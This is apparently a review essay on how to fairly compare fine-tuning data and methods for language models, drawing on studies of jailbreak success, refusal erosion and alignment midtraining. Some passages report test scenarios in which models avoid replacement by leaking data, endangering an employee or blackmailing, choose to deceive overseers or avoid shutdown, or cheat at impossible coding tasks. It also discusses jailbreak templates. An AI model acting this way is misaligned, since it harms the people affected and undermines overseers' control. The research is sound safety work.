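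Matching the number of examples makes sense when people have to write or check each one. Matching the number of tokens roughly matches compute if every model gets SFT, but not if the methods differ. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. DPO also needs the original model's probabilities, which adds about 2*ND*, and it trains on two responses per prompt. If all responses are equally long and the prompts are short, DPO therefore takes about 2 × 8/6, or 2.7, times as much compute per prompt as SFT.

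A compute budget should also include the compute used to make the training data. In their jailbreak study, for example, Gupta and colleagues generated 320,000 responses per model just to select the training prompts.

Recipes can be unequally tuned even when they are trained with identical settings. The Tülu 3 team found that the better of its two preference mixes changed with the learning rate. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, Lones (2021) advises researchers to reimplement all the models they are comparing and optimise each to the same degree. He warns against comparing a carefully tuned model with one left on its default settings.

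The number of attempts matters even when the settings make no difference. If scores vary between runs only by luck, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of two runs will on average be 0.56 points above the mean, and the best of ten will be 1.54 points above it. A recipe with ten attempts therefore gains nearly a point on a rival with two. To limit this advantage, the researcher gives each recipe the same number of attempts, chooses settings on one set of questions, which Lones calls a validation set, and takes the final scores from a separate held-out test.

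### Tülu 3 and SmolTalk

*Fixing It in Post* is the most thorough comparison of open SFT datasets in this literature, and the small grid of base models and datasets shown earlier comes from it. Djuhera and colleagues limited the comparison mainly to SFT because other methods require data in a specific form, such as the pairs of responses used in DPO. They chose Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM2 1.7B because the developers of the two datasets had used them, so they could check their own training against published results.

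SmolTalk and the Tülu 3 mix are similar in size but differ in content. SmolTalk has 1,043,917 examples, about 11% more than Tülu 3. About 70% of its examples are multi-turn conversations, compared with less than 5% for Tülu 3. SmolTalk has more editing, creative writing and advice, while Tülu 3 has more mathematics. Safety and non-compliance examples make up only 3.3% of SmolTalk, a far smaller share than in Tülu 3, and all of them come from one set of synthetic tasks called Smol-Constraints.

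The team used Magpie, a system in which language models label training data, to find out which examples were good. Llama 3.3 70B assigned each example to one of 12 kinds of task and rated the user's request from "very poor" to "excellent". It also rated multi-turn conversations from 0 to 5. For single-turn examples, a separate reward model scored the response, and the system subtracted the score of a reference model's response to the same request. Other labels covered difficulty, language and safety.

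Four of the researchers checked 100 examples between them and agreed with 91% of the request-quality labels and 93% of the response-quality labels. The labels still depend on which model assigns them, since a Qwen model gave far more "excellent" ratings to the same kind of data.

The team then built a new mixture, TuluTalk, by sampling about 100,000 examples from each dataset and keeping only those with excellent requests and highly rated responses. This left about 80,000 examples, but the Llama model trained on them was worse at coding than the models trained on either sample. The strict filtering had also reduced the share of information-seeking requests to 12%, compared with 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk.

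The team therefore added 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from the task categories that had shrunk. Llama's score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 48.76 to 51.22, a difference of only four problems out of 164. Applying the revised rule to the full datasets produced a mixture of 808,000 examples.

The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Tülu 3 mix | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
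|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.74 | 50.32 | 51.38 | 51.62 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 31.13 | 35.16 | 35.49 | 35.89 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 43.90 | 47.68 | 47.85 | 48.34 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.89 | 48.67 | 47.61 | 48.94 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.19 | 32.45 | 31.92 | 32.68 |

TuluTalk has the highest average on all five base models, though it has 14% fewer examples than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. Djuhera and colleagues report that it also stayed ahead on Llama after a further stage of DPO. Orca-AgentInstruct did worse than the other datasets on both models that the team trained on it.

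TuluTalk's lead over the better of its two source datasets is always less than half a point, so repeated runs are needed to confirm it. In the trial with smaller samples, SmolTalk was still ahead of both versions of TuluTalk on Llama and SmolLM2. The ranking of the two source datasets is less stable, since SmolTalk scores higher on Llama and both SmolLM models but lower on both Qwen models.

The 14 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. None tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, refuses harmless ones or behaves well as an agent. TruthfulQA is the closest to a safety test, but Ren and colleagues found that its scores correlate with general capability. On Llama, SmolTalk scored 55.74 on TruthfulQA and Tülu 3 scored 46.41. Without this benchmark, SmolTalk's average lead on Llama would shrink from 1.06 points to 0.42.

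The study therefore provides good evidence about capability but almost none about alignment. Its scores do not reflect any benefit from the safety examples in the Tülu 3 mix, and they cannot show whether TuluTalk makes a model safer or more dangerous than its sources do. The team did not use the safety labels when selecting data.

### Six training objectives

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, reversed the design by keeping the data fixed and varying the objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. They tested both safety and capability, and asked how much safety a model loses when trained on harmless specialist material. Earlier work had shown that such training can make a model easier to jailbreak.

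Besides SFT and DPO, they tested four other objectives.

| Objective | What it does |
|---|---|
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before the prompt, in training and in use |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it |
| ORPO | Combines SFT with a preference between two responses |
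| KL regularisation | Penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities |

ORPO stands for odds ratio preference optimisation. Vennemeyer and colleagues write the quantity it minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

The SFT term trains the model to reproduce the good response *y⁺*, and the preference term trains it to make *y⁺* more probable than the bad response *y⁻*. The constant λ sets the weight of the preference term.

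The team trained five models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their developers had already fine-tuned them as assistants, so they were not base models. The four sources of training data were GSM8K, engineering questions from a test called SuperGPQA, legal questions and cybersecurity questions. Every run used the same learning rate and batch size and stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. The team then sent each model harmful requests disguised by five kinds of jailbreak and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that a fixed classifier marked as successful.

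With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives led to similar attack success rates but affected capability differently, with ORPO lagging in mathematics. In this range, the results depended more on the starting model than on the objective.

With 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the objectives differed in safety as well. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on GSM8K, the attack success rate rose fastest under SFT, with DPO close behind, and was lowest under ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO's attack success rate was 0.6 points lower than inoculation prompting's (8.7% versus 9.3%), but its accuracy was 13.5 points lower (60.0% versus 73.5%).

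Inoculation prompting had different results on another measure of safety, in which the team asked the models questions designed to reveal narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic traits. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting endorsed such traits more often than before. ORPO and KL regularisation produced no statistically significant change.

The data was not perfectly controlled. DPO and ORPO need rejected responses, and the team included unsafe ones, so these two objectives had safety information that plain SFT did not. ORPO's good results may come partly from that extra data. The team also used the same learning rate for every objective instead of tuning it for each one. Tülu 3 used a DPO learning rate ten times lower than its SFT rate. Even the "large" budget is small by developers' standards, since the Tülu 3 mix has more examples than the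 longest of these runs had tokens.

### Crossing data with method

Varying only the data or only the method doesn't show whether the result depends on the part held fixed. Researchers can test this with a factorial design, training one model for each combination of dataset and method. Suppose datasets X and Y produce these invented failure rates on a safety test:

| | Data X | Data Y | X minus Y |
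|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12% | 9% | +3 |
| DPO | 6% | 8% | −2 |
| DPO minus SFT | −6 | −1 | |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect across the levels of the other factor. For the data, this is

$$\frac{(12-9)+(6-8)}{2} = 0.5$$

so X fails half a point more often than Y on average. Switching from SFT to DPO changes the rate by −6 points with X and −1 with Y, which gives a main effect of −3.5.

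The interaction measures how much the effect of the data depends on the method:

$$(12-9)-(6-8) = 5$$

If the interaction were zero, the difference between X and Y would be the same under both methods. Here the interaction is ten times as large as the main effect of the data. Y does better under SFT and X does better under DPO, so a researcher who tested only one method would recommend the dataset that does worse under the other.

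Which dataset is better depends on the training method. Averaged over SFT and DPO, Y's failure rate is half a point lower than X's, but that average assumes people use the two methods equally often. If a share *w* of users train with SFT and the rest with DPO, X's average failure rate exceeds Y's by 3*w* − 2(1 − *w*), or 5*w* − 2, points. Y therefore has the lower average failure rate when more than 40% of users choose SFT, and X does when fewer do. For anyone who can choose both the dataset and the method, X with DPO is the best option because it fails least often.

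An interaction doesn't always change which recipe is better. In the earlier invented example with base models P and Q, recipe A was better on both, by 5 points on one and 3 on the other, which is an interaction of 2 points.

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested every combination of six objectives and four datasets. The figures below are attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over all attacks and token budgets, with 95% margins of error of 1.0 to 1.9 points.

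| | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL regularisation | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

ORPO has the lowest rate on GSM8K, conditional fine-tuning has the lowest on SuperGPQA, and inoculation prompting has the lowest on the other two. Outside GSM8K, though, the differences are mostly too small to rank the objectives. KL regularisation is 3 points worse than SFT on GSM8K and 0.9 points better on SuperGPQA. This apparent interaction of 3.9 points is one of 90 such two-by-two comparisons in the grid, some of which would look striking by chance.

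These averages also fit poorly with the team's statement that SFT and DPO are consistently more vulnerable, because on GSM8K both have lower rates than inoculation prompting, conditional fine-tuning and KL regularisation. Averaging over all budgets may hide differences that appear only in longer training, so the grid is weak evidence for choosing a method at any particular budget.

The fine-tuning method seems to make a much larger difference in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), which compares models before and after either SFT or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT raised the average harmfulness score by 0.83, while reinforcement learning left it about the same (−0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

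Full factorial designs are rare because each added factor multiplies the number of runs. Two datasets, three methods, two base models, four learning rates and three seeds require 144 training runs. If each took as many GPU-hours as the final SFT run of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the total would be about 27,000 GPU-hours.

### Removing one part at a time

A developer with a good mixture often wants to know which parts of it matter. The usual approach is leave-one-out ablation, which means training on the whole mixture, then training again without one part and comparing the scores. The Tülu 3 team ran a test of this kind when it removed its safety data. Testing all seven categories in the Tülu 3 mix this way takes eight runs, while training on every possible combination of categories would take 128.

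Leave-one-out ablation can mislead when parts of a mixture overlap. Suppose a mixture contains two similar sets of refusals, and the trained model complies with 5% of harmful requests. Removing just one set raises the rate to 6%, because the other teaches nearly the same thing, but removing both raises it to 25%. Leave-one-out ablation would measure each set's effect as one percentage point, and a developer who deleted both as unimportant would increase compliance with harmful requests by 20 points.

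The opposite mistake occurs when two parts work only in combination. If removing either one raises the rate from 5% to 25%, each seems to lower the rate by 20 points, but removing both may also raise it by only 20. Adding the separate effects then gives twice the combined effect. A developer who suspects that two parts overlap or depend on each other can run a small factorial test, which compares models trained with both parts, with each alone and with neither.

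Removing data also changes the proportions of the rest. Without its safety examples, the Tülu 3 mix would be 40% mathematics instead of 36%. The researcher can replace the removed examples with others, which also keeps training the same length, but the experiment then compares the safety data with its replacement. If the researcher runs both versions and the score falls by a similar amount in each, neither the shorter training nor the replacement data is likely to be the cause.

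### Data designed for a different method

A developer whose dataset loses a controlled comparison can object that the common training method was unfair to it. This is clearest for preference data, because SFT trains the model only on the chosen responses and wastes the rejected ones, along with the developer's work in choosing informative contrasts. Datasets for reinforcement learning may contain only prompts, so SFT can't use them unless someone writes responses, which would create a new data recipe.

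The objection is sound and limits what a controlled comparison can establish. A dataset that performs worse than its rivals under SFT is a worse choice for people who use SFT, but it may still be part of the best full recipe.

The researcher can also compare full recipes by training the same base model on each dataset with its developer's own method and settings, then running the same tests on each result. This comparison cannot show whether the data or the method made the difference, but it is fair to recipes whose data and method were designed for each other. Limiting total compute keeps a recipe from winning only because it used more.

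*ThinkSafe* (2026) includes both kinds of comparison. It introduces a method for making reasoning models safer by training them on refusals they generated themselves, including the reasoning that led to each refusal. The main experiments kept each rival method's original training configuration, so the number of training examples differed. SafePath, which teaches models to begin their reasoning about harmful prompts with a short reminder to consider safety, had the fewest. ThinkSafe could have performed better simply because it had more data.

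To check whether the number of training prompts explained the gap, the researchers retrained SafePath on the same prompts as ThinkSafe. SafePath's average rate of harmful responses was then 11.50%, compared with 4.50% for ThinkSafe, so the number of prompts does not explain the gap. SafePath may still have done worse because its settings were chosen for a much smaller dataset. Ruling that out would require tuning both methods equally at the new size.

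## How training before and after the recipe changes its effect

A recipe that wins a controlled comparison may lose on another base model, as SmolTalk did on Qwen. It may also lose its lead during further training, which most released models go through but most comparisons leave out.

For recipes A and B, base model *b* and later training *s*, a developer wants to know

$$\Delta(b, s) = \text{score}(A, b, s) - \text{score}(B, b, s)$$

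A controlled comparison gives Δ for a single base model, usually with no later training. Several experiments from 2026 show how much Δ can change when *b* or *s* changes.

### Rankings that change with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built one software framework for 51 fine-tuning algorithms and used it to compare eight of them on Qwen 2.5 models that Alibaba had already fine-tuned as assistants. Li trained the models on the GSM8K maths problems and tested them on 1,319 new problems from the same set. The table gives the percentage solved and omits two reinforcement-learning variants that did poorly. SGRPO is also a reinforcement-learning algorithm, while IPO, KTO and SimPO are relatives of DPO.

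| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO comes last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. It differs from DPO in two ways: it doesn't compare the model with its earlier self, and it divides each response's log-probability by the response's length. It maximises the average of

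$$\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should lead. Li also compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. A developer who relied on that test would have rejected the algorithm with the best score at 7 billion.

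The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the reversal might have come from LoRA rather than model size. Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA and with full training to check, and the scores differed by at most 1.6 points. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation, although only full training at 7 billion parameters could rule it out.

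The scoring rule matters more. The scores above count only answers in the required format. A more lenient scorer raises SFT's result at 7 billion parameters by 3.9 points and lowers SimPO's by 4.9, which puts them at about 80.3% and 80.9%. Nearly all of SimPO's lead over SFT at that size therefore comes from formatting. At 1.5 billion, the scorer made little difference, so SimPO's 16-point deficit there was real. The deficit disappeared at the larger size, but there is little sign that SimPO became better than SFT at mathematics.

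The table also shows that a recipe can add little to a strong starting model. SFT raised the score by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by less than one point at 7 billion.

Li did not test safety, and each score at 7 billion parameters comes from what is effectively a single run. The choice of algorithm also mattered mainly on the task used for training. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five algorithms spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The results are a good reason to distrust rankings from small models, but they don't show which algorithm would make a large model safer.

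### The same examples can teach different values

A set of examples usually fits more than one general rule, and a model's earlier training helps determine which rule it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a midtraining stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss a model specification and the reasons behind it.

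In a toy experiment, the team wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One attributed them to a preference for affordable things and the other to a preference for American things. The team trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about one of the specifications, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

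After training on the cheese conversations, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these preferences less strongly, so the effect depended on both stages. Anyone who tested the cheese data on only one of these models could easily have concluded that the data alone caused that model's preferences.

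The team then tried the method on a more serious problem. A model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tool use. As a baseline, the team skipped the documents and fine-tuned a model on conversations that included written reasoning. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

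| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The baseline recipe closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score on Qwen2.5 and 74% on Qwen3, although the two models are the same size and come from the same developer. Adding documents therefore had a larger advantage over the baseline on Qwen2.5 (43 points) than on Qwen3 (7 points).

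More fine-tuning data can also reduce that advantage. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The documents helped at every size, and on Qwen2.5 adding them gave about the same result with a fortieth of the fine-tuning data. On Qwen3, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up at the largest sizes, where both versions came close to zero harmful actions. Either the documents had stopped helping or the test had become too easy to show any remaining benefit.

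The method also depends on fine-tuning data that fits more than one rule. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all of the models on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

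The team tested the models on new cases where the motives conflicted. With GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit version chose the profitable crew 92% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The rates fell to 13% and 46%, even though each model had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents. When asked about the charter, the charter version still endorsed it about as often as before.

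Most of these results come from one seed, but the drops are very large and the same sensitivity appeared in two smaller models. Developers draw their fine-tuning data from many sources, and some examples probably conflict with their specification, so the clean result in the cheese experiment may be hard to reproduce in a full pipeline.

### Six models that looked alike after SFT

Researchers could allow for differences between base models more easily if ordinary tests revealed them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a difference that those tests missed. They started from a partly trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had seen 49 billion tokens, made six copies, and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source:

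- ordinary web text
- web text chosen by a different filter
- writing about how AI models should behave
- safety text, in which harmful scenarios and unsafe draft responses come with critiques
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

Every copy then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. The team repeated these stages with three seeds. After SFT, the web and safety versions differed by about one point on refusal, capability and instruction following. The web version refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety version 88.2%.

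DPO then reduced refusal in both, as a side effect of training for helpfulness. The team measured the loss, which it calls erosion, on each test:

$$E = R_{\text{after SFT}} - R_{\text{after DPO}}$$

where *R* is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses.

| Test | Erosion, web version | Erosion, safety version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
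| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety version was slightly behind after SFT but about 7 points ahead after DPO, so a developer choosing between the two after SFT would have had no reason to prefer it. After DPO, it also refused significantly more than three of the other four versions. It did not refuse significantly more than the version trained on educational text, which is odd if the protection comes from safety content. Training on text about how AI should behave gave no consistent protection, even though that text contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

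Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. The team trained the web and safety versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web version lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety version lost 6.1. After training on a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

The order of the text also mattered. Two further copies trained on the same filtered web text and safety text in opposite orders, so a list of everything in their pretraining corpus would not distinguish them. Erosion on the three tests was 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points with the safety text last, and 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points with it first.

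The effect may be much smaller in a commercial model. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already seen 504 billion, the safety text's advantage fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with wide variation between seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5 points. The safety text's share of total training seems to matter more than its absolute amount, and a 1% share of 4 trillion tokens would require finding or writing 40 billion tokens of safety text, which is a lot.

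The safety version also did not show better judgement about what to refuse. It refused more harmless requests than the web version and was slightly less capable, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in harmful content between the two versions' responses. The experiment is better evidence that early training affects how well a behaviour survives than that this particular text makes models safer. A repeat on Pythia, a different 1-billion-parameter model, supports that reading. Average erosion was 25.3 points for the web version and 10.5 for the safety version.

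### How much survives later training

*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether documents added before fine-tuning still affect the finished assistant. The researchers pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on ordinary web text, one on web text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One of these last two got documents showing AI systems behaving well, and the other got documents showing them behaving badly. Each test question described a scenario and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving an overseer or avoiding shutdown. The figures below are for questions on the same subjects as the synthetic documents.

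| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

All four models then received the same SFT and DPO. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on the positive documents 9%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, but the prompts also differed, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole change.

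The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before fine-tuning, but afterwards it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target that behaviour. The reversal is not a general rule, because some of the harm lasted through fine-tuning when they added similar documents only near the end of pretraining.

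Documents showing good behaviour worked nearly as well when added late in training as when spread throughout. Adding them only in the last 1% of training led to 15.2% misaligned choices after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% when they were spread throughout, and used about a tenth as much synthetic text. The team did not test reinforcement learning, and because each pretrained model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, they did not have enough compute to repeat the runs with other seeds.

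OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) extended the experiment to a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the positive documents, one on the same amount of the negative documents, and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

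- On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models kept the expected order, but with smaller gaps.
- On most tests of chat behaviour, the positive and negative documents led to similar scores. On one test, the negative documents did better. Both kinds did at least as well as no documents on every test.
- On tests of agents, which included cheating at impossible coding tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly.

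A study using only the multiple-choice questions would have missed most of this. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of text may have been too small, and the fading that Lu and colleagues found in heavily pretrained models makes this plausible. Geodesic Research, which ran the original study, has since described alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once models go through production fine-tuning.

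Anthropic reports better persistence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories did not target the test scenarios. After a small amount of ordinary chat training, the models blackmailed someone in a fictional dilemma 19% of the time, compared with 65% without the documents.

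To see whether such gains last, the team prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, the company's smaller line:

| Version | Constitutional documents | SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General |
| 2 | Yes | General |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
| 4 | Yes | Questions about the model's values and beliefs |

Kutasov and colleagues put all four versions through reinforcement learning in settings that reward harmless behaviour, and tested them during this training. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. The team also reports that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthened each other's effects, giving a better final model.

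Versions 1 and 2 are the most directly comparable because they share the same SFT data. But version 2 also had more training, because version 1 skipped the documents. The extra training could have an effect of its own. In the OLMo experiment, 500 million extra tokens of plain web text alone reduced erosion by 5.6 points. Training on OpenAI's negative documents also gave chat test results at least as good as training on no documents. Training version 1 on an equal amount of unrelated text would separate the effect of the constitution from the effect of extra training.

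Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings are compatible because the later training was so different. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of behaviour the documents described, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. This probably explains the different results, but it has not been proven, because the documents, models and tests also differed.

The trading experiment by Baines and colleagues offers some support. It compared two ways of fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B on assignments that fitted both motives. After SFT, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34 points over a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8 points. When acting on either motive leads to the same reward, the reward does not favor the motive the developer wanted.

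### Testing on several bases and after later stages

Showing that a recipe is better in general requires testing it on base models of different sizes as well as different families, and reporting the result for each. An average is not enough. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 7.9, 10.4 and 7.5 points below DPO on the three smaller models, but 2.0 points above it on the largest. The average difference of −6.0 points describes the smaller models fairly well but has the wrong sign for the largest. It would also have been different if Li had tested two large models and one small one.

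Extra runs on one base model cannot make up for this. Suppose Δ varies between base models with a standard deviation of τ, and luck in training adds an error with a standard deviation of σ each time a researcher measures it. With *k* base models and *n* measurements on each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}}$$

If τ is 4 points and σ is 1, eight measurements on a single base model give a standard error of 4.0. Two measurements on each of four base models take the same number of runs and reduce it to 2.0. The formula assumes that the chosen models are a fair sample of the ones people will use. Four sizes of Qwen are not a fair sample, because they share a developer and much of their training.

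Researchers should also repeat the tests after whatever training would normally follow the recipe. They should report the scores before and after that stage as well as the drop, because a model that rarely refuses to begin with can only show a small drop. On Pythia, for example, the web version's refusal rate fell from 84.3% to 59.0% and the safety version's from 79.6% to 69.1%, so the web version refused more often than the safety version before that stage but less often after it.

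Outsiders rarely know what further training a commercial developer does after applying a safety recipe, but even a rough substitute can be informative. The arithmetic training that lowered the OLMo web version's refusal by 17 points used only 4,000 problems. A researcher comparing safety recipes can add a similar stage with little extra training and see which recipe's gains remain afterward.

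## Random variation between training runs

Training the same base model twice with the same recipe produces two different models. Part of any gap between two recipes is therefore due to chance, which can affect a comparison at four points.

| Source | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Order of the examples, tiny rounding differences in the hardware | More runs per recipe |
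| Prompts | Which requests the test happens to contain | More prompts |
| Responses | Which words the model happens to sample | More responses per prompt |
| Checkpoint | The point in training at which the researcher saves the model for testing | A stopping rule fixed in advance |

A margin of error calculated from one model's test results accounts for random variation in the prompts and responses, but not between training runs. Suppose a recipe produces models that comply with 10% of harmful requests on average, but the one model a researcher trained complies with 13%. A test with 100 prompts will measure that model's rate as 13%, give or take about 3 points. A test with 100,000 prompts will measure it almost exactly, but the result will still be about 3 points above the recipe's average. The researcher can estimate how much individual runs vary around that average only by training more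 models with the same recipe.

### The same pretraining corpus, three times

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's weaknesses depend on chance in pretraining and fine-tuning. They started from DataDecide, a public collection that includes base models with 1 billion parameters. Its developers trained three of these models, with different seeds, on each of 25 pretraining corpora. The paper calls the corpora "data recipes", which refers to the sources and filtering of the pretraining text, not to fine-tuning data.

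The team fine-tuned every base model the same way, with SFT on a version of the Tülu 3 mix followed by DPO. They did this twice per base model, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. This gave 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and a judge model called WildGuard marked which responses were refusals. The team then took each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models. Because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of a rate, even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. A standard correction removes this effect:

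$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{r_{aa}\, r_{bb}}}$$

Here *r_ab* is the measured correlation between models *a* and *b*, and *r_aa* and *r_bb* are the reliabilities of their rates, which the team estimated by comparing two halves of each model's responses. On one corpus, models with the same base had a measured correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, which gives 0.984. The averages over all 25 corpora were as follows.

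| Pair of models | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different fine-tuning seed | 0.984 |
| Same corpus, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different corpora | 0.779 |

Two models with the same base fail on nearly the same prompts. When their bases come from separate pretraining runs on the same text, the correlation between their failures is 0.173 lower, and when the text also differs, it drops by only another 0.032. These three cases ranked in the same order for every corpus.

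Random variation between training runs matters to anyone who uses one model to find out which attacks work. Chang and colleagues compared 91 reusable jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a second model 67% of the time when the two shared a base model, but only 27% of the time when they came from separate pretraining runs on the same corpus.

Repeating a pretraining run with the same seed does not reproduce the same model. The team pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, starting weights and data order. After fine-tuning, models from these repeats and the original correlated at 0.844, much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the figure for a shared base. Parallel hardware does not always add numbers in the same order. In a short trial, the weights of repeated runs already differed after the first training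 step.

### How often a model breaks

The corpus mattered more for how often a model failed to refuse than for which prompts it failed on. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates among three sources.

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | 49% | 12–70% |
| Base model within a corpus | 32% | 16–59% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 19% | 11–37% |

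The intervals are so wide that the corpus may not matter more than random variation between pretraining runs. The shares also depend on the measurement. When a different judge model scored the same responses, the corpus accounted for 23% and the base model for 49%. On harmless prompts, the corpus accounted for 12% and the base model for 72%.

WildGuard also counted many refusals as compliance. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% by its labels and 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. Two of the authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand to check whether this error had created the main result. Models with the same base still agreed more closely than models from different pretraining runs.

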